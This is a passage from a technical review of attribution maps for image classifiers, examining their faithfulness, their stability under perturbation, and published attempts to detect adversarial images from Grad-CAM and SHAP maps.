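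The theorem describes worst cases, so a particular trained network may behave better than the worst case. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets that include images. The plain gradient does better for very small changes because it measures the local slope directly. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM++, because its scores are generally neither complete nor linear in this sense, but this does not guarantee that its maps are reliable.

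The theorem does not affect the narrower interpretation of SHAP scores given earlier, that they are average effects of replacing baseline content. It also does not rule out a working detector, because a detector does not have to infer how the class score responds to each pixel.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry overlapping information, a ranking of them cannot be both faithful to each model and stable across models unless it leaves some features unranked against each other. If two features are nearly interchangeable, equally good models may rely on different ones, so a ranking that always puts the same one first is wrong for at least one model. The work is not about images, but neighbouring pixels usually carry much the same information, so a similar conflict is likely when someone retrains an image classifier.

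### Using a map to find a fault

In the watermark experiment, GradientSHAP maps were poor evidence of whether a network had learned a shortcut. Changing the watermarks in the test images showed this much more clearly, because it lowered the AUC of the confounded networks but not the balanced ones. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test. Once someone debugging a classifier has a specific question, running the model many times on suitable inputs can work better than a complex attribution method.

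Someone must suspect the watermark before testing for it directly. A map may help with that, but it can also lead people to suspect faults that do not exist. The balanced networks' maps highlighted the watermark too, so a developer might try to correct a network that was working properly. Clark and colleagues warn that this could reduce its performance. Conversely, Adebayo and colleagues point out that an analyst could mistake an integrated gradients map for a legitimate explanation when it came from a network with shuffled labels.

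Whether people find a map convincing is therefore a poor measure of its usefulness for debugging. The 13 people who compared Grad-CAM++ with Grad-CAM in the 2017 study did not have to predict a label or find a fault. A fair test would give people faulty and sound classifiers, with and without maps, and count how often they correctly judged whether each classifier was faulty.

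## How maps change when an image is perturbed

A detector based on attribution maps works only if adversarial images produce different maps from ordinary images. Harmless changes, such as camera noise or file compression, must also leave the maps largely unchanged, or the detector will raise false alarms. Stability is separate from faithfulness. For example, Fake-CAM gives every image the same map, so its maps are perfectly stable but reveal nothing about the classifier.

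### Curvature

Suppose a perturbation δ leaves the predicted class unchanged. The gradient map of a class score *f* at image *x* is $\nabla f(x)$, and for a smooth classifier it changes by approximately

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H(x)\,\delta.$$

*H* is the matrix of second derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which the gradient at one input value changes as another input value changes. If *H* stretches no perturbation by more than a factor of λ, the L2 size of the change in the map is at most about λ times the L2 size of δ. When curvature is high, λ is large, so a slight change to the image can produce a very different map.

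A small perturbation can change the gradient substantially while hardly changing the class score. Suppose a class score depends on one pixel through $f(x) = x + 50(x-0.5)^2$. At *x* = 0.5 the gradient is 1. If the pixel brightens by 0.01, the score rises by only 0.015, but the gradient doubles to 2 because the second derivative is 100.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a bound for a classifier with a single layer, $f(x) = h(w^\top x)$. The gradient map changes by at most

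$$\sup|h''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x'-x\rVert,$$

and the integrated gradients map with baseline *u* changes by at most

$$\Big(\sup|h'|\,\lVert w\rVert + \tfrac12 \sup|h''|\,\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x-u\rVert\Big)\lVert x'-x\rVert.$$

The bound for integrated gradients includes a term that doesn't depend on curvature, because the multiplier *x* − *u* changes whenever the image does. Neither bound covers networks with several layers, so for a deep classifier they are only a guide to what to look for.

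A network built from ReLUs is linear between the points where a ReLU switches on or off, so its second derivatives there are zero and its gradient map is constant. The map jumps when a ReLU switches. For example, the gradient of ReLU(100(*x* − 0.5)) is 0 at *x* = 0.499 and 100 at *x* = 0.501, while the output rises only from 0 to 0.1. For a ReLU network, high curvature means that a small perturbation crosses many switches or a few with large jumps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises earlier work in which researchers exploited these jumps to build tiny perturbations that substantially altered gradient maps and Grad-CAM heatmaps but left the prediction almost unchanged.

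The weights in Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ depend on the part of the network between the chosen layer and the logit. ResNet-50 ends with the pooling layer that CAM requires, so Grad-CAM's weights for a given class are the same for every image, and a perturbation changes that class's heatmap only by changing the feature maps. Grad-CAM++ also uses α, which depends on the total activation, but its weights will change little if α stays near 1/2.

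Exact Shapley values are computed without derivatives. If a perturbation changes the class score of every masked image by at most 0.1, each marginal contribution and each region's SHAP value change by at most 0.2. Mild camera noise might stay within that 0.1 limit, but an attack that changes a logit by 5 exceeds it.

### Measured stability under ordinary changes

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) compared maps before and after each of five changes to the image: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, brightening, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression. It used about 70,000 images and four networks, and scored only the pairs in which the predicted class stayed the same. It tested Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and LIME. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on masked images, much as KernelSHAP does.

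The table gives their averages for ImageNet. SSIM compares local patterns, and rank correlation compares the order of the scores across the whole map. Top-100 overlap is the number of entries among the 100 highest scores in both maps, divided by the number among the 100 highest in either.

| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation | Top-100 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.93 | 0.314 |
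| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.21 | 0.060 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.14 | 0.037 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.16 | 0.072 |

The rank correlations here use the usual scale, where 0 means no relationship. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale them so that 0.5 means no relationship, and their published averages appear to use that scale. They describe values of about 0.60 for integrated gradients and GradientSHAP as moderate, but these correspond to correlations of only about 0.2 on the usual scale. An overlap of 0.037 means the two GradientSHAP maps share about 7 of their top 100 entries. Some of this instability may come from GradientSHAP's random sampling, which can change the map even when the image stays the same.

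Grad-CAM was the most stable method on all three datasets. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar attribute this to its coarse grid, which smooths out local changes. Most of a heatmap's pixel scores are interpolated, which makes a high rank correlation easier to achieve than if each pixel were scored separately. Grad-CAM++ was not part of the comparison, but it uses the same grid and would probably do similarly well. LIME's low SSIM suggests that KernelSHAP could also score poorly, since both methods can divide the altered image into different superpixels.

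Rotating or shifting the image lowered the scores more than the other changes did. The comparison was position by position, so a heatmap that followed a rotated dog perfectly would still score lower. A lower score after rotation or shifting is therefore weak evidence that the explanation changed.

The exact averages may also be unreliable because the published shares of images that kept their class are inconsistent. The reported average for ImageNet is 63.3%, but the highest shares listed for the five changes average 41%. The large gap between Grad-CAM and the pixel-level methods is more credible than any individual figure.

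### Classifiers trained on adversarial images

Adversarial training generates adversarial versions of the training images and teaches the network to label them correctly. It discourages sharp rises in the loss near a training image, so it should favour gentler slopes and less curvature. Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes). For each dataset, they measured the maps on 1,000 test images that all the networks classified correctly.

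When Bhusal and colleagues added Gaussian noise that did not change the prediction, the maps of adversarially trained networks kept more of their structure, as measured by SSIM. The maps were also sparser, with more of the total score on fewer pixels. The Gini index measures this sparsity from 0, when every pixel has the same absolute score, to nearly 1, when one pixel has all of it.

Relative output stability (ROS) got worse. ROS is the largest ratio, over inputs near the image, of the relative change in the map to the change in the logits, so lower values are better. The table also includes networks with an extra block that blurs the feature maps during adversarial training.

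| Map and dataset | Gini index, ordinary / adversarial | ROS, ordinary / adversarial / adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Fashion MNIST | 0.54 / 0.74 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 |
| Gradient, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 / 0.68 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 |
| Gradient, ImageNette | 0.51 / 0.53 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |
| Integrated gradients, Fashion MNIST | 0.77 / 0.83 | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 |
| Integrated gradients, CIFAR-10 | 0.61 / 0.71 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 |
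| Integrated gradients, ImageNette | 0.63 / 0.66 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 |

The higher ROS may mean, as Bhusal and colleagues suggest, that maps can fluctuate even when the logits barely move, but the ratio can also rise when maps become steadier. For example, if noise changes a map by 10% and the logits by 0.5, the ratio is 0.2. If the same noise changes the map by only 5% and the logits by 0.2 after adversarial training, the ratio rises to 0.25 even though the map changes half as much. Sparse maps also tend to have a higher ROS, because the formula divides each pixel's change by its original score and many of their scores are close to zero. The increase in ROS is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training destabilises maps.

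The blurring block lowered ROS in every row, but never quite to its level under ordinary training. (For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, one of the paper's tables lists 4.36 and another lists 4.16, which is below that level.) Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette. Accuracy under PGD rose there only from 1.6% to 12.2%, and the gradient maps became only slightly sparser.

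Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, explain the sparsity by the norm that limits the attack. To a first approximation, an attacker who can change each input value by up to ε can raise the loss by

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} g^\top\delta = \epsilon\sum_i |g_i|,$$

where *g* is the gradient of the loss. Training against this attack therefore penalises the sum of the absolute gradients, known as the L1 norm. An attacker with an L2 limit can raise the loss by ε times the ordinary length of *g*. Gradients of (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a length of 5, so the L2 attacker does equally well against either. The L-infinity attacker gains 7ε from the first and 5ε from the second, so training against that attacker favours the sparse gradient.

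Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with two layers of weights. As the data and the network grow and the attack limit shrinks at a suitable rate, training selects an optimal classifier that minimises the average L1 norm of its gradients plus a measure of its complexity. The proof uses a variant of adversarial training that matches the standard form only for certain losses. In experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, raising the limit on the training attacks reduced the L1 norm of the gradients and made them sparser. Hoyer sparsity, which ignores the overall size of the gradient, also rose, so the maps were not just fainter. Training against L2 attacks did not increase Hoyer sparsity.

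None of these measurements used Grad-CAM++, DeepSHAP or KernelSHAP. The closest evidence for heatmaps is in *ANROT-HELANet* (2025), which shows Grad-CAM heatmaps for a network trained to resist attacks and noise. The hot region began to move away from the object at an attack strength of 0.20 in three of four example images, and at 0.25 in all four. These results cannot show how much the training helped, because they rest on a visual judgement of four images and include no ordinary network for comparison.

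### Which maps to compare when the class changes

Suppose an attack makes a classifier label a photograph of a dog as "cat". The "dog" map of the original and the "cat" map of the altered copy should then differ simply because they explain different classes. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar call this comparison ill-posed as a test of stability, so they exclude such pairs.

| Maps compared | What can make them differ |
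|---|---|
| "Dog" map of the original and "cat" map of the altered copy | The change of class and the perturbation |
| "Cat" map of the original and "cat" map of the altered copy | The perturbation |
| "Cat" map of the altered copy and "cat" maps of ordinary images classified as "cat" | The perturbation, the dog in the picture, and normal variation between images |

A detector has to make the comparison in the last row, because it doesn't have the original image. The ordinary images in this comparison should include dogs that the classifier mistook for cats without any attack. Otherwise, the detector may learn to recognise a dog labelled "cat" and flag the classifier's ordinary errors as attacks.

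A paired difference can be consistent and still give a poor detector. For example, a summary of the map, such as its total absolute score, might average 100 for ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 25. If every adversarial copy scores exactly 10 less than its original, comparing the two always identifies the adversarial copy. But if the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen adversarial image scores below a randomly chosen ordinary one only 61% of the time, which gives an AUC of 0.61, not much better than chance.

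### A linear classifier with 10,000 pixels

The class can also change while its map stays almost the same. Take a linear classifier with 10,000 pixels, where each weight in the "cat" logit is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight. The logit rises by

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1.0,$$

which is enough to change the prediction if "dog" was ahead by less than 1.0 and its own logit stays put. Each pixel's contribution, measured against a fixed baseline, changes by only 0.0001. If a pixel was 0.5 above its baseline, its contribution was 0.005 in absolute size, so the change is 2%. The gradient map does not move at all, because it consists of the weights.

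The contribution map changes by 0.01 in L2 norm, while Bhusal and colleagues' bound for integrated gradients would allow a change of 1.0. The bound is only an upper limit, so a high value does not mean that the map will change much.

The contribution map sums to the full 1.0, which is the "cat" logit minus its value at the baseline. The total SHAP score therefore gives a detector no information beyond what it could get from the logits and a fixed baseline.

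A linear classifier's gradient map is the same for every image, so it cannot help to identify an attack. Its contribution map is the image minus the baseline, with each pixel multiplied by a fixed weight, and contains no information beyond what is in the pixels. A deep network is non-linear, so its gradient map depends on the image and can be more useful.

A coarse heatmap spreads a change in the logit over fewer values, so each value changes more. In a network that ends with average pooling, the CAM values add up to the logit, apart from a constant. A rise of 1.0 in the logit, spread evenly over a 7 by 7 grid, is about 0.02 per cell, or 200 times the change per pixel in the linear example. However, rescaling the heatmap to run from 0 to 1 removes an even rise like this, provided no cell was below zero, so only an uneven change would remain visible.

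### Heatmaps before and after an attack

In *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, Kotyan and Vargas (2021) attacked a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD, which changed all the pixels slightly, and with a "pixel attack", which changed a few pixels strongly. They then drew Grad-CAM heatmaps for the correct and the wrong class on the original and attacked images.

Kotyan and Vargas report how heatmaps changed in example pictures, without measuring the overlap. Under PGD, the heatmap for the predicted class stayed in roughly the same region. The heatmap for the correct class became badly distorted, and the heatmap for the wrong class moved towards the region that had supported the correct class. A map of the predicted class could therefore look normal even when the label was wrong, with heat on the dog in a picture labelled "cat". Under the pixel attack, heat moved towards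 the altered pixels or away from them, while the heatmap for the correct class changed little.

*STROKE* (2026) describes a similar shift for an attack that covers small parts of the image, nominally at most 2% of its area. In its ResNet-50 examples, the heat often moved away from the main object. By contrast, *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (2019) shows a blackbird whose gradient-type map looks much the same before and after an attack, although the network misclassifies the altered copy. These examples are also hand-picked, but they fit the expectation that localised attacks move heatmaps more than attacks spread thinly across the image.

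Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, measured maps for 189 ImageNet photographs and an EfficientNetV2B0 classifier. They kept the top 15% of pixels in each map and compared them with a mask of the object, dividing the area that both cover by the area that either covers.

| Images | Accuracy | Grad-CAM overlap with object | LIME overlap with object |
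|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.94% | 34.66% | 24.78% |
| FGSM | 58.73% | 33.67% | 24.57% |
| BIM | 45.50% | 32.75% | 24.63% |

The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in small steps and keeps the total change within a limit. Accuracy fell by almost half under BIM, but the Grad-CAM overlap fell by less than two percentage points. Nur and Sadat conclude that the overlap is not sensitive enough to reveal an attack.

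The averages include many images that the classifier still labelled correctly, which could hide a larger change in the others. But even if the whole fall came from newly misclassified images, their average overlap would have dropped by only about 3 points under FGSM and 4 under BIM. The test also compares the heatmaps from before and after the perturbation only with the object, not with each other, so heat could move from a dog's head to its back without changing the overlap.

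These studies used Grad-CAM, not Grad-CAM++, and compared altered images with their originals. In ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ uses positive weights to combine the same feature maps for either class, so its heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" may resemble each other even more than Grad-CAM's do. If so, the position of the heat in a Grad-CAM++ heatmap would be less likely to reveal an attack that spreads small changes across the image.

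### SHAP maps before and after an attack

SHAP maps keep negative scores and the units of the class score, so they could reveal changes that a rescaled heatmap hides. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025), a study of radio signals, found that Shapley values fell, and more of them turned negative, as a PGD attack became stronger. By the efficiency property, Shapley values sum to the class score minus the baseline score. If the values explain the correct class, as the use of labelled signals suggests, their sum must fall whenever the attack lowers that class's score more than it lowers the baseline score. In that case, the trend mostly shows that the attack worked.

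Saito and Wang (2019), in *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*, compared SHAP-style maps of original and adversarial photographs, each computed for the predicted class. They attacked an Inception-v3 classifier with BIM and made the maps using integrated gradients from the SHAP framework. Across 1,000 ImageNet test images, the absolute scores tended to be smaller on the adversarial versions. In their main example, the classifier was 99.00% confident that the original showed an African elephant and 99.21% confident that the altered copy showed a ping-pong ball, but the scores for "ping-pong ball" were visibly smaller than those for "African elephant".

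Saito and Wang suggest that the network has too little "evidence" for its prediction on an adversarial image. Completeness makes that interpretation doubtful. If the maps explain probabilities, the scores in each map must add up to about 0.99 minus the baseline probability, which is probably small for either class, so the two totals would be almost equal. Smaller absolute scores would then mean that less positive and negative evidence cancels out, as when scores of 1.2 and −0.2 replace 3 and −2. If the maps explain logits, the totals could differ, because many different logits are compatible with a probability of 99%. Saito and Wang do not say which output they used.

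They also trained a detector on the SHAP values of 10,000 pairs of original and adversarial images, keeping 20% for testing. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the values, classified 99.0% to 99.2% of the test images correctly. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 99.8% to 99.9%. The results were almost the same whether the attack aimed for any wrong class, a randomly chosen class or the second most likely class.

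Attacks with random targets spread the predicted classes widely, so in that test the detector probably did more than learn which wrong labels the attack tends to produce. It may still have learned to recognise the noise. Saito and Wang set ε, the size of each step in their formula, to 0.1, but do not give the number of steps or the pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a single step would be about 25 of 255 grey levels, which is often visible.

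The paper reports no test with random noise of the same size and no comparison restricted to images with the same predicted class. It also doesn't compare the SHAP detector with one trained on the pixels or logits, and it uses the same attack for training and testing. The accuracies show that BIM with these settings leaves a strong trace in the SHAP values, but they don't show that the trace comes from how the classifier reached its wrong decision.

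### Three possible reasons for a remaining difference

An adversarial image classified as "cat" might have an unusual map for that class because it lies near a decision boundary, is unlike the training data, or is classified using fragile features. Which attacks should be easiest to detect depends on which of these reasons applies.

An attack that searches for the smallest successful change, such as Carlini-Wagner, usually leaves the image just past the decision boundary. A little noise could then return the image to its original class and change its map. PGD and BIM keep raising the loss after the label has changed, so they can move an image far beyond the boundary. The 99.21% confidence in "ping-pong ball" suggests that the image is not close to a boundary, although confidence does not directly measure how much the pixels would have to change to reach the boundary.

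*Beyond False Stability* (2026) tested a related idea on models that match images with text, measuring how far an image's internal features moved when noise was added to its pixels. The features of PGD images moved slightly less than those of ordinary images under weak noise, but much more under strong noise. This pattern fits better with adversarial images sitting in a small pocket, where slight changes have little effect but a larger one pushes the image out. If they simply sat right beside a boundary, their features should have moved more under weak noise too.

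The experiment measured features, so attribution maps may not follow the same pattern. Noise probes, which detect attacks by adding noise and measuring the response, would need a carefully chosen noise strength. The difference in movement also disappeared in adversarially trained models, so a detector that relies on that difference might fail on the classifiers that resist attacks best.

An attack may produce an image unlike any the network was trained on, and such an image may have an unusual map. *STROKE* offers some visual support with a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of ResNet-50 features. Ordinary images formed fairly coherent groups, while the altered ones were more scattered and several lay outside the dense areas. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together but can distort larger distances, so the plot cannot show how far the images moved.

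The attack also affects how unusual an adversarial image is. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) found that perturbations from FGSM, PGD and BIM resemble random noise, while those from Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool follow edges already in the image. The study's detector, which is sensitive to noise, had a lower AUC for the latter two attacks.

Comparing detection rates across attacks can help tell these two possible causes apart. If closeness to the decision boundary makes a map unusual, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool images should be the easiest to detect. If the cause is noise unlike the training data, FGSM, PGD and BIM images should be easier. A detector that does better on PGD than on Carlini-Wagner is probably responding to the noise, in which case random noise of the same size should also trigger it.

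**Reliance on fragile features.** A classifier may use faint textures that help it label ordinary images but that an attacker can easily reverse. An adversarial image of a dog could then contain the fine texture that the network associates with cats but not a cat's ears or outline, while an ordinary image of a cat would contain all of these. A sufficiently detailed "cat" map might show the difference, but a 7 by 7 heatmap cannot separate the texture of a dog's head from its shape because both occupy the same cells.

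Lunk and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarial training makes gradient maps follow shapes and outlines more closely, as expected if the network had stopped using fragile textures. Sparser maps are weaker evidence of this, because the penalty on the L1 norm can produce them whether or not the discarded features were fragile. Training against L2 attacks should also discourage fragile features, yet it did not make the maps sparser. A more direct test would be to add only the faint cat texture to ordinary dog photographs and check whether their "cat" maps resemble those of adversarial dogs more than those of real cats.

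## Detecting adversarial images from Grad-CAM-type heatmaps

A heatmap-based detector has to reduce each heatmap to a number and choose a threshold for that number, without access to the original image. NoiseCAM examines the incoming image's own heatmap. Most other detectors make a cleaned or reconstructed copy of the image as a substitute for the original, then check whether the explanation changes. Published results range from chance level to more than 90% of attacks detected, but the heatmaps may contribute little to the best results.

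### NoiseCAM

Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues (2023), in *NoiseCAM*, attacked VGG-16 with DLFuzz, a testing tool that searches for a small perturbation that changes the prediction and activates as many of the network's units as possible. They found at least one adversarial version for 48% of 5,000 ImageNet images. They scaled each perturbation to between 25% and 400% of its original strength. As a control, they added Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation to the same images.

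The simpler of the two detectors measures "behaviour deviation", which is how much a layer's Grad-CAM heatmap changes when the image changes. The detector uses principal component analysis, a compression method, to make a cleaned copy that keeps 99% of the image's information. It treats the remainder as noise and measures its mean and spread. It then makes at least 50 noisy copies by adding random noise with the same mean and spread to the cleaned copy. If the heatmap of the incoming image deviates clearly more than those of the noisy copies, the detector flags the image as adversarial. The heatmaps come from the first convolutional layer of VGG-16's fifth block, which reacted most strongly in tests.

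Tan and colleagues counted a layer as "compromised" by an attack if its deviation exceeded the median deviation under Gaussian noise. Half of the noisy images exceed that median by definition, so a layer that responded to attacks exactly as it does to noise would count as compromised 50% of the time. At the lowest attack strength, the reported rate was about 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. At some other strengths, it reached 80%.

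NoiseCAM, the second detector, needs no cleaned copy. It takes the gradients of the predicted class at the network's third convolutional layer and computes two sets of weights. Grad-CAM++ gives each feature map a single weight $w_k^c$, while LayerCAM gives each cell its own positive gradient. NoiseCAM subtracts the LayerCAM weight from the Grad-CAM++ weight and multiplies the result by the activation:

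$$M_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \big[w_k^c - \mathrm{ReLU}(g_{ij}^k)\big]\,A_{ij}^k\Big).$$

The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then groups bright points that lie close together. Tan and colleagues set its search radius to 2 and the number of neighbouring points to 3. If the map contains more than three clusters, the detector labels the image adversarial. Tan and colleagues do not say how bright a cell must be to count as a point.

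The reasoning behind NoiseCAM is that the Grad-CAM++ map contains both the perturbation and the details of the object, whereas the LayerCAM map contains only the details, so the difference should be the perturbation. The formula does not guarantee this. In the earlier example of an 80-cell layer, which involves no attack, three feature maps are active in 15, 4 and 2 cells. With gradients of 1, the Grad-CAM++ weights are 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, and the LayerCAM weight is 1 in every active cell. All the differences are negative, so the NoiseCAM map is blank. With gradients of 0.01, the Grad-CAM++ weights are 0.070, 0.020 and just under 0.010, and the LayerCAM weight is 0.010, so the NoiseCAM map highlights the two larger regions.

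In a real network, the subtraction may remove very little. Tan and colleagues do not report α for the third convolutional layer, but Lerma and Lucas found that it was close to 1/2 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. If it is also close to 1/2 in the third layer, the difference is negative only in a cell whose positive gradient is larger than the sum of the other positive gradients in its feature map. This would seldom happen because the layer has 112 by 112 cells, so the NoiseCAM map would look much like an ordinary Grad-CAM++ heatmap.

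Their example maps are nevertheless blank for an original image and a copy with Gaussian noise, but bright for the adversarial version. Over the whole test set, NoiseCAM was more accurate than behaviour deviation and caught more of the attacks. But it also wrongly flagged more of the harmless images, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it does not respond to Gaussian noise. The paper shows this comparison only in a chart and reports no AUC for it.

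Attack strength did not significantly affect NoiseCAM's performance. At 25% of its original strength, a perturbation may no longer change the label, so the detector could be responding to the perturbation's pattern rather than to a wrong decision. The Gaussian control cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it matches the perturbation's size but not its structure. Tan and colleagues note that DLFuzz perturbations form clusters, whereas Gaussian noise is spread evenly. A better control would flip each perturbation left to right before adding it, which keeps the clusters but should remove most of the effect on the label.

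### NoiseCAM on German traffic signs

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection* (January 2026), a preprint without peer review, tested NoiseCAM on 32-by-32-pixel images from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 classes. The classifier, a small network with three convolutional layers, labelled 90.3% of unaltered test images correctly. The method section describes DLFuzz attacks, which succeeded on 52% of the images, but the detailed results are for FGSM, with ε from 0.01 to 0.10 and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

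The preprint replaces the original decision rule, which counted clusters, with a score for how concentrated the brightness is in each NoiseCAM map. It flags an image as adversarial if the score exceeds the median score of images with Gaussian noise. Tan and colleagues had used a Gaussian median to judge layers rather than images.

This rule flags about half of all noisy images, whatever the map contains. If adversarial images had the same scores as noisy ones, the detector would also flag about 50% of them. According to the abstract, the detector identified adversarial inputs in approximately 53% of cases. On that reading, it would have done only about three percentage points better than a detector with no information.

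The detailed results suggest that 53% is an accuracy, not a true-positive rate, because it matches the best accuracy in the FGSM tests. Accuracy is the share of all images, adversarial or not, that the detector labelled correctly. The preprint does not list false-positive rates, but its other figures imply them. Those figures also imply equal numbers of adversarial and non-adversarial images, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

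| Test | True-positive rate | Implied false-positive rate | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, Gaussian-median threshold | 38.1% | 50% | 44.0% | 0.392 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 45.2% | 42% | 51.8% | 0.52 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.10 | 32.3% | 26% | 52.9% | 0.53 |

In the overall test, the detector flagged harmless images more often than adversarial ones. Its AUC was 0.392, which means that adversarial images tended to have lower scores than harmless ones. Reversing the rule would have raised the AUC to 0.608, but a rule reversed after seeing the results would need to be tested again on new images.

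A stricter threshold would not make the detector useful in the FGSM tests. If the scores of clean and adversarial images are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUC of 0.53 means that a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate would catch about 6% of the attacks.

The preprint also reports results for the Grad-CAM++ map alone, without subtracting LayerCAM. Its AUC was between 0.50 and 0.55, about the same as NoiseCAM's, which fits the suspicion that the subtraction adds little. A detector that used only the classifier's confidence had a much higher AUC, between 0.78 and 0.83, and caught more than 90% of the attacks. It also raised many false alarms, flagging at least 56% of clean images if the test set was again split evenly between clean and adversarial ones. The preprint describes the confidence detector as less accurate overall than the explanation-based ones, but the accuracies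 it reports for the confidence detector, 57.1% to 67.1%, are higher than those for the explanation-based detectors.

NoiseCAM's results also varied between signs. At ε = 0.10, the AUC was between 0.73 and 0.76 for the three best classes, including "no passing" and the 60 km/h limit. For the worst classes, including "road work" and "keep left", it was around 0.35 or lower. Some of this spread must be due to chance, since there are 43 classes and some have few images. If the rest is not, an attack raises the score for some signs and lowers it for others, so a single threshold cannot work for all signs. In the preprint's example images, the adversarial maps still covered the sign and were only a little dimmer and more diffuse.

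The images are much smaller and the network is shallower than in the 2023 experiment, the detailed tests use a different attack, and the score replaces the cluster count, so this is not a replication. NoiseCAM may still work on large photographs with its original rule, but there is no published detection rate from an independent test to show it.

### Comparing the heatmaps of two labels

Sim and Song (2025), in *A Generalized Framework for Adversarial Attack Detection and Prevention*, report much better results. Their detector works as follows:

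1. The classifier labels the incoming image. This is label A.
2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, reconstructs the image. A second classifier labels the reconstruction, which gives label B.
3. Grad-CAM produces one heatmap for label A and another for label B.
4. The detector takes the ten highest-scoring points from each heatmap and measures how well the two sets of points separate.
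5. If the measure is above 0, the detector flags the image as adversarial.

The measure is the silhouette coefficient. For each point, let *a* be its average distance to the other nine points from the same heatmap, and *b* its average distance to the ten points from the other heatmap. The point's value is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the detector averages this over all 20 points. If the points in each set are about 2 pixels apart and the two sets are 32 pixels apart, *s* is (32 − 2)/32, or about 0.94. Sim and Song chose the threshold of 0 after plotting the coefficients of their test images, most of which were close to 0 for originals and close to 1 for adversarial images.

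The restoring networks were trained to rebuild images and label them correctly, using 50,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 50,000 adversarial versions made with either FGSM or PGD. Label B therefore comes from a system trained to undo attacks, and whenever that system succeeds on an adversarial image, the two labels disagree. The heatmaps may add no information beyond that disagreement.

According to the description of the method, both heatmaps explain the incoming image. If they also use the same classifier and labels A and B are equal, the heatmaps are identical. Each point in one set then coincides with a point in the other, so *b* is exactly nine-tenths of *a*, and the coefficient is −0.1 wherever the points lie. The detector never flags such an image. It can therefore flag an image only when the labels differ, and comparing the heatmaps can only remove some of the flags that label disagreement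 alone would produce.

They would probably cancel few. Classes such as "cat" and "truck" usually have their hottest points in different places, and even a small shift raises the coefficient above 0. If the software takes the ten points from the enlarged heatmap, they are probably neighbouring pixels around a single peak, so moving the peak by one cell of the original grid is enough to bring the coefficient close to 1.

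One of the paper's illustrations suggests a different procedure, in which the heatmap for label B is computed from the reconstructed image. The heatmaps could then differ even when the labels agree. Some of the difference would come from the reconstruction itself, because the reconstructions are rather poor copies, with an SSIM of about 0.53 for ordinary images.

The detector's mistakes suggest that the labels are the main signal. Sim and Song found that missed attacks had identical heatmaps, which they attributed to a failure to restore the label. They traced false alarms to pairs of similar classes, such as cats and dogs or trucks and cars, which two classifiers are most likely to label differently.

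The table gives results for a ResNet-18 classifier, with a restorer trained on FGSM images. It includes two other detectors that Sim and Song ran on the same images. Feature Squeezing applies simple filters and checks whether the label changes. Zero-Mean adjusts the brightness, faintly overlays a Grad-CAM heatmap on the image, and makes the same check. The false-positive rates in the last row follow from the published precision and recall.

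| Images flagged | Sim and Song | Feature Squeezing | Zero-Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.9% | 29.9% | 57.4% |
| BIM | 96.0% | 91.7% | 29.2% |
| PGD | 95.6% | 67.0% | 9.3% |
| DeepFool | 89.7% | 85.3% | 74.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 91.3% | 43.6% | 74.2% |
| Ordinary images (implied) | 6.7% | 14.8% | about 24% |

The new detector caught more adversarial images from every attack than the other two and raised fewer false alarms. But only its restorer had trained on adversarial images from the same classifier, so the table doesn't show how much of the benefit came from that training and how much from the heatmaps. The implied false-positive rates for Sim and Song's six combinations of classifier and restorer run from about 5.5% to 10.6%. Label disagreement alone could easily produce rates like these, because the ResNet-18 classifier mislabels about 5% of ordinary test images, and the labels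 differ each time the restorer gets one of these right.

Zero-Mean caught about three-quarters of the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images but less than a tenth of the PGD ones. This is what we would expect if closeness to a decision boundary makes adversarial images easier to detect. However, Zero-Mean detects them from a change of label, not from an unusual heatmap.

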